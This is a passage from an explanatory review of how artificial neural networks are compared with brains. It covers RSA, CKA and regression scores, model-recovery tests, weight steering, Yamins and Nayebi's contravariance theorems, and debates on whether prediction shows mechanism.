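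All six designs were also candidates. In all but one case, the candidate with the correct design started training from different random weights than the target. Conditions were much better than in a real experiment, with no noise and 3,000 recorded units in each target layer.

With ridge regression, the right design scored highest for most layers, but in several layers of three of the networks, a different design had a higher median score. When the system being tested was ResNet-18, which has no feedback connections, CORnet-S, which has them, sometimes scored higher. An experimenter who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the system had feedback. With CKA, the right design always scored highest, although some of the wrong ones came close.

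With a real brain, the correct design is never among the candidates. The researchers therefore left it out of another test, to see whether the scores could at least distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer, and the difference between them was not statistically significant in 15 layers for CKA and 10 for regression. A broad claim, such as that the brain uses something like a transformer's attention, would therefore need other evidence.

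Photographs and rendered objects distinguished the designs better than images of texture and noise did, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images to compare models of V1 and V2. However, the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000 each, so its size may have contributed to the poor result.

The study also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Because AlexNet's design is closer to another AlexNet's than to the visual cortex's, the researchers suggested that regression scores may be near the limit of what they can reveal about design.

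### Recovering a model from noisy choices

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a parallel test with realistic noise, using people's choices instead of neural responses. The choices came from THINGS, an experiment that collected 4.7 million judgments of which of three photographed objects was the odd one out.

A vision network can make the same choice if it treats the two most similar pictures as a pair and rejects the third. Avitan and Golan first fitted a table of weights that transformed each network's representation to predict the human choices better. If S_ab is the similarity between pictures a and b after this transformation, the probability of choosing c is

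exp(S_ab/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)].

T sets how variable the choices are. Suppose an apple and a pear have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a hammer. The network rejects the hammer 79% of the time if T is 1 and 58% of the time if T is 2. The researchers set T so that each network's choices were as variable as people's. (A participant agreed with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.)

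Each of 20 fitted networks then generated artificial choices. For each network's choices, all 20 were reset to their original representations, fitted with new weights on some of the choices, and tested on the rest. If the procedure works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best. Guessing would identify that network 5% of the time.

The network that had generated the choices scored highest less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is typical of a small experiment. Even with 4.2 million, it scored highest less than 80% of the time. The errors also followed a pattern, with one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly outscoring the networks that had generated the choices. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help.

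The fitting seems to have caused much of the problem. Networks whose representations started far from human judgments needed large changes to fit those judgments, and the changes moved their representations towards those of the other networks. When such a network generated the choices, other networks often predicted them better than its own original representation did after refitting. Networks whose fitted representations varied along many dimensions were also harder to recover.

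Avitan and Golan found that allowing fewer adjustable weights made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting the human choices. A researcher who always chooses the most flexible fit because it predicts best may therefore lose the ability to identify the correct network. This loss could be much larger or smaller for neural recordings, which provide many measurements per picture instead of one choice per trial. The correct network was also always one of the candidates in this experiment, an advantage that brain research lacks.

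### A change that the next layer cancels

The competition between the 20 networks involved fitted weights, but a trained network can also hide differences from anyone who looks only at its outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how this happens in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. In such a network, the first matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input into hidden activity, and the second, W₂, turns the hidden activity into the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

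(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Multiplying the first layer by Q changes the hidden activity, and multiplying the second by Q⁻¹ cancels the change. In the table's example, the network outputs the sum and the difference of two inputs. Each pair of brackets holds the weights into one unit.

| | First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
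| Altered network | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (⅓, 1), (⅓, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |

For the inputs 1 and 1, the original network has hidden activity (1, 1) and the altered one has (3, 1), but both output 2 and 0. Across the four combinations of 0 and 1, their hidden layers respond as systems A and B did in the earlier example. The CKA between these layers is therefore 0.78 and the RSA is 0.59, although the two networks produce the same output for every input.

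Two networks that compute different functions can just as easily score as alike. If the original network keeps its first layer but its second-layer weights become (1, 0), (0, 1), it outputs the two inputs unchanged instead of their sum and difference. Its hidden activity stays the same, so every measure applied to the hidden layer gives a perfect score.

Regression would have treated the altered hidden layer as equivalent to the original, because it can undo the stretch. It would no longer do so if the altered network had an extra hidden unit that responds to a third, irrelevant input and has an outgoing weight of 0. The altered layer would still predict the original one perfectly, but the original couldn't predict the extra unit because it has no information about the third input.

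Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, comparing many networks as their weights moved randomly among solutions to a task. How well one layer predicted another depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Scores were highest for hidden layers that carried irrelevant information as well as what the task required, because the regression could use the extra information.

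When Braun and colleagues required the sum of squared weights to be as small as possible, the task and the inputs completely determined the distances between stimuli in the hidden layer. The hidden representations could then differ only by rotations and reflections, which RSA ignores. The task and the inputs also determined the distances in solutions that minimised the size of the hidden activity and the second layer's weights, although these distances could differ from the first set. RSA is therefore a much better guide to function when there is good reason to think both systems have solutions of the same restricted kind.

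One such reason could be noise in the connections. In the altered network, the first hidden unit can reach 3, which triples the effect of any error in its outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues proved that this noise does the least damage when hidden activity and outgoing weights are small, so a system that needs to tolerate it should end up with one of the restricted solutions. Noise in the input doesn't favor these solutions, because its effect depends only on the product of the two layers' weights. The need to do well on new data doesn't favor them either. If brains and artificial networks both have to cope with unreliable connections, they may arrive at similar representations for that reason and not just because they perform the same task.

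The proofs apply to linear networks, but nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. The researchers engineered this pattern deliberately, and ordinary training had produced a hidden layer that reflected the digits. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a network's answers alone determine how it represents its inputs.

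### When a simple feature dominates

Training can also produce misleading representations even when nobody intends it to. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned to report both facts perfectly on new lists.

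The layer just before the output used both facts in the same way, since each output unit only took a weighted sum of that layer's activity. Yet the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer's activity, and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy input, and almost no trace of the hard fact. Someone looking at that plot could reasonably have concluded that the network only copied one input.

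Similarity scores reflect this imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on both facts looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy fact, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. CKA has the same weakness, which is why its score hardly changed when system B lost its weaker unit.

The imbalance has at least two causes. One is that networks learn simple features sooner, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the activity. Training on the hard fact first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Another cause is that there are more ways to compute a complicated feature than a simple one.

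The two toy networks that detect when exactly one of two inputs is on always give the same answer, but the correlation between their squared distances is −0.92 and the CKA between them is 0.04. A low score is correct for comparing their mechanisms, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether they perform the same task. In the larger networks, several such partial solutions can combine to compute the hard feature, which spreads its activity over many directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

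This also affects noise ceilings. Suppose two people's brains represent simple features in the same way but compute complicated ones by different routes. Predicting one person's recordings from the other's would capture only the simple features, so a model that captured only those would reach the ceiling. Lampinen and colleagues found a case of this kind, in which networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on several easy ones more than they resembled each other, although the networks trained on easy tasks couldn't do the hard ones.

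The biases also appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, and with several training methods, though some combinations weakened or reversed them. Whether brains have the same biases is an open question. The experiments also used unrelated features, whereas in natural pictures a complicated feature can often be partly predicted from simpler ones.

As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system gets the right answers, but the patterns it works with look unrelated to the quantities they encode, so a researcher who examined only those patterns would learn almost nothing about what it was calculating. Nothing suggests that a brain or an ordinary trained network obscures its computations this much.

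### Turning neurons into specialists

Rotating a network's activity patterns doesn't change its RSA or CKA scores, but it can turn a specialised neuron into an unspecialised one. Suppose one digit evokes the pattern (1, 0) in two neurons and another evokes (0, 1), so each neuron responds to only one of the digits. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is still √2, but the second neuron now responds equally to both digits.

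Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, 20 in the usual way and 20 with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded neurons with the same favourite digit for responding alike. In the usual networks, neurons responded to several digits in varying degrees. With the extra term, the neurons separated into groups specialised for particular digits. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

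To measure the reorganisation, the team treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates were its responses to the stimuli. They then used a measure based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to calculate how well the distances between neurons in one network could be matched to those in another. A score of 1 means the two clouds of points have the same shape.

| Similarity to the usual networks | Usual training | With specialists |
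|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The networks with specialists were as similar to the usual networks, by RSA and CKA, as the usual networks were to one another. Yet the two kinds of network differed in more than which digits their neurons responded to most. In the specialist networks, neurons that responded most to the same digit had stronger connections with each other, and estimates of which neurons contributed to each answer overlapped less between digits. The specialist networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, getting 28% right compared with 32% for the usual networks.

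CKA worked as its designers intended. The team's own measure was tested under easier conditions, since the extra training term acted on exactly the property that it detects. It would be more impressive if the measure also revealed differences that nobody had deliberately introduced. Bertram and colleagues recommend using it alongside the usual measures, as a sign that two networks with high CKA may be organised differently and should be examined further. They don't claim that it identifies circuits.

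In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, 5% of the neurons were often enough to get nearly the same RSA and CKA scores as the whole population. Samples drawn from a few groups of similar neurons did almost as well as samples that covered all the groups. A model could therefore match the population closely on these scores while having no counterpart for many of the recorded neurons.

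### Moving the weights without moving the answers

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* describes a method that changed a network's Brain-Score while barely affecting its answers. The method is easiest to see in a network that computes w₂ × w₁ × x, with both weights equal to 1. Raising both weights to 1.1 changes their product to 1.21. Raising w₁ to 1.1 and lowering w₂ to 0.9 changes the product only to 0.99, and a small correction, to about 1.105 and 0.905, brings it back to 1. Repeating the change and the correction can take the weights to 2 and 0.5, which is the kind of change that Braun and colleagues described.

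A large network has millions of weights, so the researchers use the Hessian, a matrix that describes how quickly the outputs drift from their original values as the weights move in each direction. They take a small step in directions where the drift is close to zero, then briefly retrain the network to restore its original outputs on a fixed set of pictures. They recalculate the directions after each step or every few steps. To raise or lower a quantity such as a similarity score, they choose whichever of these directions change it most.

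When the researchers steered the IT score of Brain-Score's leading network, the altered versions gave the same top answer as the original for at least 94% of images. Their scores had a range of about 0.10, wider than the whole spread across seven architectures, but they were measured partly on the images and recording sites used for steering. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. This smaller figure is the better guide to how much the network's general resemblance to IT had changed. A second network, the lowest scorer of the seven, moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images.

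CKA proved even easier to change. The researchers steered a vision transformer away from its original representation. Changing its weights by only 1.3% made its highest CKA with any layer of the original lower than an untrained transformer's, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Random weight changes that lowered accuracy as much left CKA above 0.98, so damage alone does not explain the drop in CKA. The researchers also steered the transformer towards a larger one, which raised the average CKA between them from 0.78 to 0.96. The steered transformer gave the same answers as before on 96% of the pictures used to hold its outputs steady, and on about 90% of new ones.

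These experiments changed representations, which doesn't necessarily change how a network computes its answers. A smaller experiment is more informative about computation. The researchers trained a recurrent network to remember three bits, each set by the latest pulse on one of three inputs. It stored the eight possible memories as eight stable patterns of activity, and its activity stayed still when no pulses arrived. They then moved its weights in random flat directions, without aiming for any particular score. Afterward, its activity never settled into a stable pattern but kept drifting within eight separate regions, one for each memory. The output stayed correct because most of the drift was in directions that didn't affect it.

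This network's CKA distance from the original was about the same as the distance between separately trained networks, so the score did not reveal that the stable patterns were gone. The two networks' outputs matched on familiar inputs, but their difference in mechanism showed up when the researchers made the input pulses much stronger than in training. The drifting network then lost accuracy, and the original did not.

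### Would ordinary training find these networks?

Steering proves that such networks exist close to an ordinary one. It doesn't show how often training would produce them, and the evidence suggests that training rarely produces the most extreme ones. In the memory task, networks trained from different random weights had similar representations, while the networks steered to lower CKA were much further away. Every separately trained vision network the researchers tested was closer to the original transformer than the steered version was.

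The steered networks were nevertheless stable. When the researchers resumed ordinary training on the steered memory networks, performance improved slightly, but the original representation did not return. Training therefore seems to reach some solutions more often because of where it starts and how it proceeds, not because the others don't work. Braun and colleagues' results suggest one reason for this, since training from small initial weights tends to find solutions with small weights.

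This preference is reassuring for comparisons between artificial networks. If two designs go through similar training, a difference in their scores may still reflect the designs, though it would be wise to train each one several times to check how much its score varies. The comparison with a brain is less secure, because nobody knows whether evolution and animal learning favor the same solutions as gradient descent, the usual training method. Yamins and Nayebi argue that sufficiently hard tasks leave few solutions for any learner to find. But even after the transformer had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories, its representation could still change drastically with little effect on its answers.

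## When is prediction evidence of mechanism?

A high prediction score alone cannot establish that a network works in the same way as a visual area. The pixel-reading networks scored highly, but they worked differently from the systems they matched. Many researchers conclude that a high-scoring network probably does work in the same way as the area, because a network that did should predict the area's activity. In a 2023 paper on the logic of comparing artificial networks with brains, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin identified this inference as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone would commit the same fallacy by concluding that a person with a fever has flu because flu causes fever.

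The objection is logically correct, but it applies to nearly all scientific evidence. A fever still makes flu more likely, and how much depends on how common fevers are among people without flu.

### How often would a different mechanism score as well?

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that a network and a brain area share a mechanism. If they do, the network has a 0.9 chance of a high score. Let f be the chance that a network with a different mechanism also gets a high score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared mechanism after a high score is

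0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f).

| Chance that a different mechanism scores high (f) | Probability of a shared mechanism after a high score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |

People who disagree about what a high score shows mostly disagree about f, the probability of a high score when there is no shared mechanism. When f is 0.6, a high score raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.27, whereas a low score reduces it to 0.06. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than a high score is for one.

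A second high score helps only if the two tests can mislead for different reasons. If the tests are independent and f is 0.6 for both, two high scores raise the probability to 0.36. If both tests use similar photographs, a network that relies on an accidental feature of those photographs will score high on both, and the probability stays close to 0.27.

These experiments suggest that f is high when the competing models are all deep networks. Regression sometimes gave the wrong design a higher score even without noise, and networks with quite different designs predicted human IT about equally well. But f must be much lower for models in general, because older vision models did poorly on the same kinds of test. A good score may therefore be fairly strong evidence for the features that deep networks share, but weak evidence for any one network.

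In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers behind the pixel experiments, and his colleagues argued that benchmarks are the wrong kind of test because most only measure how well networks predict responses to a collection of images. They wanted experiments that vary one property at a time to test a hypothesis about how vision works. For instance, people recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely on texture. Pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another should reveal this difference, whereas ordinary photographs may hide it. In terms of the example, a controlled experiment can have a much lower f than a benchmark.

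In one of the published commentaries, Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a network's reliance on texture is evidence against that network and others like it, and researchers can build another that relies on shape. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't make a high benchmark score stronger evidence for a particular network.

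### What has to match?

Estimating f requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a standard called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M, which Cao and Yamins (2021) take as their starting point in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. Under 3M, the variables in the model must correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

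Heeger's equation for V1 cells predicts well, but it satisfies 3M only if something in the brain carries out the division in the equation. Heeger proposed a mechanism for this division, but researchers came to doubt that mechanism. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Craver used the term "phenomenal models" for models that describe or predict a phenomenon without identifying what produces it.

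A strict reading of 3M would rule out most artificial networks, since their units don't produce spikes and most researchers consider their training method biologically implausible. Cao and Yamins think this reading is too strict because every neuroscientist leaves things out. An experimenter who averages a neuron's spikes over time and across repeated trials assumes that their exact timing doesn't matter for her question. Modellers simplify in a similar way when they have each unit apply a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If physiologists find a better description of a neuron, modellers can adopt it.

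Cao and Yamins's revised standard, 3M++, adds two conditions. One is that the model must run, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the real system, including new examples, and produces the behaviour to be explained. A diagram of brain areas joined by arrows fails because it can't recognise anything. The hypothetical model that Yamins's team supplied with the correct category of every picture also fails, because it doesn't compute the category from pixels. Cao and Yamins take its poorer predictions of IT as evidence that having to compute the answer constrains what happens inside a system.

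The other condition concerns how to compare the model with a brain. No two monkeys have identical visual systems, and researchers usually can't pair their neurons one to one. Cao and Yamins therefore propose comparing a model with an animal the same way researchers would compare two animals. Researchers first find what kind of transformation, such as a weighted sum, they need to predict one monkey's IT from another's. They then use the same kind to predict a monkey's IT from the network. If one monkey's IT predicts 70% of the explainable variance in another's and the network predicts only 50%, the network is still missing some of the mechanism. If the network also predicts 70%, it resembles a monkey as closely as another monkey does, by this measure.

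Under these conditions, a comparison can detect some differences in mechanism. Both toy networks respond when exactly one input is on, but only the one with hidden units C and D represents which input it is. The best weighted sum of A and B, the other network's hidden units, therefore explains only a third of C's variance, and C and D explain none of A's. The comparison would correctly show that the networks work differently.

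3M++ less clearly satisfies the second half of the original requirement, which concerns causes. The activity that drives a network's answers might match brain activity that is only a by-product of the real process. The network would still run and match that activity well, but its dependencies would not correspond to causal relations in the brain. Cao and Yamins conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models at an abstract level, but this conclusion depends on such coincidences being rare.

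### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The best reason to expect such coincidences to be rare is that a hard task may have few solutions. In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins describe two extremes. If a task has only one good solution, any system that performs it well must have certain features, so a network and a brain that both perform it well will share them. If a task has many unrelated solutions, the features of any one system depend largely on its history. They argue that a difficult task shared by a network and a brain tightly constrains both. Yamins and Nayebi call this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions decreases as the task gets harder.

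Making the task harder eliminates one of the two toy networks. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, both networks output the difference between them. If the networks must output the difference for every pair of values between 0 and 1, the network with C and D still succeeds, but the network with A and B fails. For example, when both inputs are 0.5, A is 1 and B is 0, so the network outputs 1 instead of 0.

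The principle also offers an explanation for why neurons respond as they do. Olshausen and Field trained a network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low, and it developed filters similar to the ones researchers use to describe V1. Cao and Yamins concede that large networks don't reduce to a short formula that a person can reason with, and they think this is why critics call the networks unintelligible. But they believe that knowing which constraints produced a system is another way of understanding it.

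The principle has some experimental support. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike, even though their weights became more different. But the principle was informal, because nobody had defined how to measure a task's difficulty or count its solutions.

### From matching answers to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, published in August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems. They compare the activity z in corresponding layers of two networks, 1 and 2, before each unit applies its nonlinear step.

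The layers are weakly aligned if one linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's activity into the other's for every input in the task:

z₂ = T z₁ + a,

where the map T must not lose any information. They are strongly aligned if every unit has a partner in the other network whose activity is the same except for its scale. Identical copies of a unit count only once. The networks that encode an object's height and width are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned, because one has a unit for each dimension and the other has units for their sum and difference.

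Their first theorem is that weak alignment in two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, as long as the task uses the units. The proof depends on the nonlinear step, which in many networks is a rectifier. A rectifier leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so its output has a kink where the input crosses zero. Suppose height and width are measured from their averages, so that both can be negative. One network's outputs have kinks where height or width is 0, and the other's have kinks where height plus width or height minus width is 0. A linear map cannot move a kink, so it cannot match the two networks' next layers. If the next layers do match, the units must have matched too.

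A unit that is always positive produces no kink, and a unit with outgoing weights of 0 has no effect on the next layer. The theorem therefore covers only "used" units, whose activity crosses zero during the task and affects what follows. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task for a layer as m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has d units, at least

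m/d

of them must have partners. If a task requires 400 used units in a layer of 512, the theorem guarantees that at least 78% of them match. If it requires only 50, the guarantee falls to 10%, although more may match in practice.

This theorem assumes that neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned. The second main result, called zippering, removes most of that assumption. It assumes that the final layers of two networks are weakly aligned and that every earlier layer is minimal, meaning that each unit does something distinguishable from what the others do. The units must then match in the second-to-last layer, in the layer before that, and so on back through the network. Exceptions exist, but weights chosen at random would have zero probability of producing one.

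Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version:

share of units matched ≥ 1 − (e² × L² × L² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d).

Here e is the mismatch in the final layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched, and d is the number of units in the earlier layer. Each step back has its own L, which limits how much the mismatch can grow in that step. Suppose e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, d is 100 and every L is 2. The formula guarantees that 96% of units match one layer back but only 36% three layers back. At four layers back the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for any real design, so it is unknown how much the theorem implies about a deep network.

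The main results cover networks with simple layers, and an appendix extends them to transformers. In transformers, the matching applies to the attention and feed-forward parts but not to the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their outputs. The authors worked out key steps with help from ChatGPT-5.5-Pro and verified the final proofs themselves. The paper is very recent, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

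### Does the choice of measure still matter?

If the theorems apply, a good linear match between two networks means that their units also match, even if no one looked for matching units. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot" and suggest that neuroscientists put more effort into measuring how hard tasks are.

They make an exception for RSA and CKA, which depend on how many copies of each unit a system has. Suppose system A, which has two units, gains eight more copies of its first unit. The new units add no information, and regression can give them weights of zero. But the nine copies contribute nine times as much to every squared distance as one, so the distances become the same as in system B. Compared with the original system A, the enlarged system has an RSA score of 0.59 and a CKA of 0.78. Electrodes that sample one type of neuron more than another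 can have the same effect.

Yamins and Nayebi describe ways to remove this redundancy before comparing systems. They also prove that a nearly perfect CKA score guarantees a good linear match, so only low scores are ambiguous. In the probability example, the 0.9 chance that a shared mechanism produces a high score may be much too large for uncorrected RSA or CKA.

Yamins and Nayebi's account predicts that, among networks that perform hard tasks well, regression scores should track similarity in behaviour better than RSA and CKA scores do. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues had found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the study included many networks with random filters and poor performance, to which the theorems don't apply. That explanation is reasonable, but they have yet to show that the result reverses when those networks are left out.

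A more fundamental objection to RSA, from Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), is that different distance measures imply different mechanisms. Suppose two pictures evoke the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) in three neurons. The patterns rise and fall together perfectly, so the distance based on correlation is 0. The Euclidean distance is about 3.7, because the second pattern is twice as strong. Researchers who use correlation assume that later areas ignore the overall level of activity, while those who use Euclidean distance assume that later areas may use it to tell the pictures apart. Both measures are common, but researchers commonly use them without checking which assumption is right for object recognition.

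The choice of distance measure has affected conclusions about real neurons. Ramírez and colleagues scanned the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view. The other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left or right. The first hypothesis explained the data better when the analysis used correlation, but the two explained the data equally well when it used Euclidean distance.

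Grujičić concludes that RSA cannot show that a deep network is the actual mechanism of object recognition. She also argues that current networks are not useful even as possible mechanisms. In her view, a good candidate should narrow the search, but the same network can support contradictory answers about what later areas use. She contrasts these networks with older models that included explicit proposals about what cells at each stage respond to.

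Philosophers have also defended RSA. Grujičić reports that Kieval argued in 2022 that two systems have matching distances because the same causal patterns link their internal mechanisms to the stimuli. Grujičić replies that the distances could still match if one system responded to shape and the other to texture, as in the experiments of Dujmović and colleagues. This reply defeats the general form of Kieval's claim, but it doesn't show how often such matches happen with ordinary stimuli, which is again the question of f.

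Her criticism of RSA is stronger than her conclusion about networks. Regression doesn't require choosing between these two distances, so a defender of deep networks could rely on regression and behavioural evidence instead. She also suggests choosing between measures by checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar mistakes. If one measure consistently predicted shared mistakes better, researchers would have a reason to prefer it for studying object recognition.

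### Do the theorems rule out networks with the same answers and different insides?

Most of the experimental changes that altered a network's representation while preserving its answers fall outside the theorems' conditions, so they don't contradict the theorems. Stretching a hidden unit and shrinking its outgoing weights, as in the example from Braun and colleagues, still counts as strong alignment because the definition ignores scale. Braun and colleagues' proofs were for linear networks, which have no kinks to force units to match. The vision transformer whose CKA fell so far kept nearly the same accuracy, which is a much looser requirement than nearly the same outputs, and CKA can also fall while the units still match.

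The memory network whose activity never settled is more revealing, because it had capacity the task didn't use, which left its activity room to drift. Similarly, the network with elephants in its hidden activity probably had far more hidden units than it needed to recognise handwritten digits. These networks aren't minimal, so they are consistent with the theorems. The important question is whether ordinary networks and brains are any closer to minimal.

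Yamins and Nayebi argue that many artificial networks may use most of their units, even if many of their weights are redundant. Whether they do depends on how a layer's width compares with the number of units the task requires, not on the total number of weights. They also note that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added units contribute to performance.

That improvement shows that some of the added units help with the task, but not that most of them do. By definition, m is at most the width of the narrowest network of the same design that reaches the same accuracy. If a layer half as wide would reach that accuracy, the theorem can guarantee partners for at most half the units in the wider layer. Raghu and colleagues found that removing all of a 512-unit layer's activity outside 25 directions had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that large networks contain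 a lot of activity that their task doesn't require, though 25 units might not have been enough, since the network may need many more to compute the activity in those directions.

There is even less evidence about brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they use less energy, but they offer no measurements. Exact copies of neurons would not prevent units from matching, since a set of copies counts as one unit under the definition. The larger difficulty is that the theorems compare two solutions to the same task, and a network that has only learned to name objects is not solving the same task as IT. IT carries information about an object's position, size and pose as well as its category, and probably supports many kinds of behaviour.

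Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that their conditions need testing. They suggest narrowing or removing parts of a layer and retraining to see how much of it a task needs. If most layers were close to minimal, a high regression score on a hard task would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. So far, nobody has shown that comparisons between networks and brains meet the conditions under which the theorems imply a low f.

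The principle also affects how to design experiments. Yamins and Nayebi recommend demanding tasks with natural stimuli, because simple tasks allow too many solutions. Bowers and colleagues want controlled manipulations, which often require simpler stimuli. A researcher could combine the two approaches by training networks on a hard task and then testing them on pictures designed to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

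### From prediction to understanding

Some models now predict so well that we can easily forget how little we know about how they do it. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) compare the success of foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular uses, with that of Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets accurately, although the theory behind it was false.

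Researchers trained neural networks on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems. Although the laws were simple and every training example obeyed them, the networks had apparently found another way to make their predictions. The related problems were a much better test of whether the networks had learned the laws than more orbits would have been.

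Serre and Pavlick raise similar doubts about Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models, and it also predicted choices in modified versions of the tasks. But critics found that even without information about the task, it sometimes predicted accurately by using regularities in the sequence of choices, and a person could not make the choices that way.

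A model of the mouse visual cortex provides better evidence of mechanism. It predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli and in new animals, and its fitted weights also contained information about each neuron's type, shape and connections. Predicting anatomy from activity is stronger evidence than predicting more activity, because a model with the wrong mechanism would be less likely to get the anatomy right. Serre and Pavlick still think the model doesn't reveal the circuits the cortex uses to compute.

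They warn that neuroscientists could replace one black box with another of comparable complexity. They propose finding out how the artificial model works and using the answer as a hypothesis about the brain. In some language models, adding a particular pattern of activity changes the response to "good" from a neutral one to "bad", and adding another changes it to the Spanish "bueno". If human concepts are organised similarly, the difference between the brain's responses to a word and its opposite should be roughly the same for many pairs of words. Experimenters can check this with brain scans or electrodes. The result would be informative even if the brain works differently.

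Accurate prediction can be useful without an explanation, however. Serre and Pavlick list applications where accuracy matters most, including adjusting electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease and controlling devices that help people walk after a spinal injury. An engineer choosing software for such a device has good reason to pick the model that predicts best, even if no one understands it. Carandini and colleagues also had a scientific reason to value prediction, since it showed how much of V1's activity the textbook account left out.

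Researchers also don't agree that mechanisms are the only proper goal of neuroscience. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) observes that the field has no fundamental theory like those of physics and relies on many kinds of explanation, which often can't be reduced to one another. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) argues that descriptive models are the foundation of mechanistic ones, because researchers have to describe a phenomenon before they can explain it with a mechanism. An accurate encoding model can therefore be valuable even if its weights correspond to nothing in the brain.

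Prediction is enough when the model will be used in conditions like those in which it was tested. A model fitted to healthy neurons might fail after an injury or a new drug, and that failure would be hard to predict from its previous scores. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) recommends using large predictive models for simulation and for generating hypotheses, and interpretable models to explain why a result holds and how an intervention would change it.

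## What must be added to prediction to identify a mechanism?

The easiest way to learn more from a prediction score is to use a stricter comparison, because researchers can reuse recordings they already have. But this also rules out the fewest explanations, since it still measures only how two sets of responses vary together. To rule out more, researchers have to choose stimuli for which competing explanations predict different responses, or change the system and measure the effect.

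### Is the model as close to a brain as another brain is?

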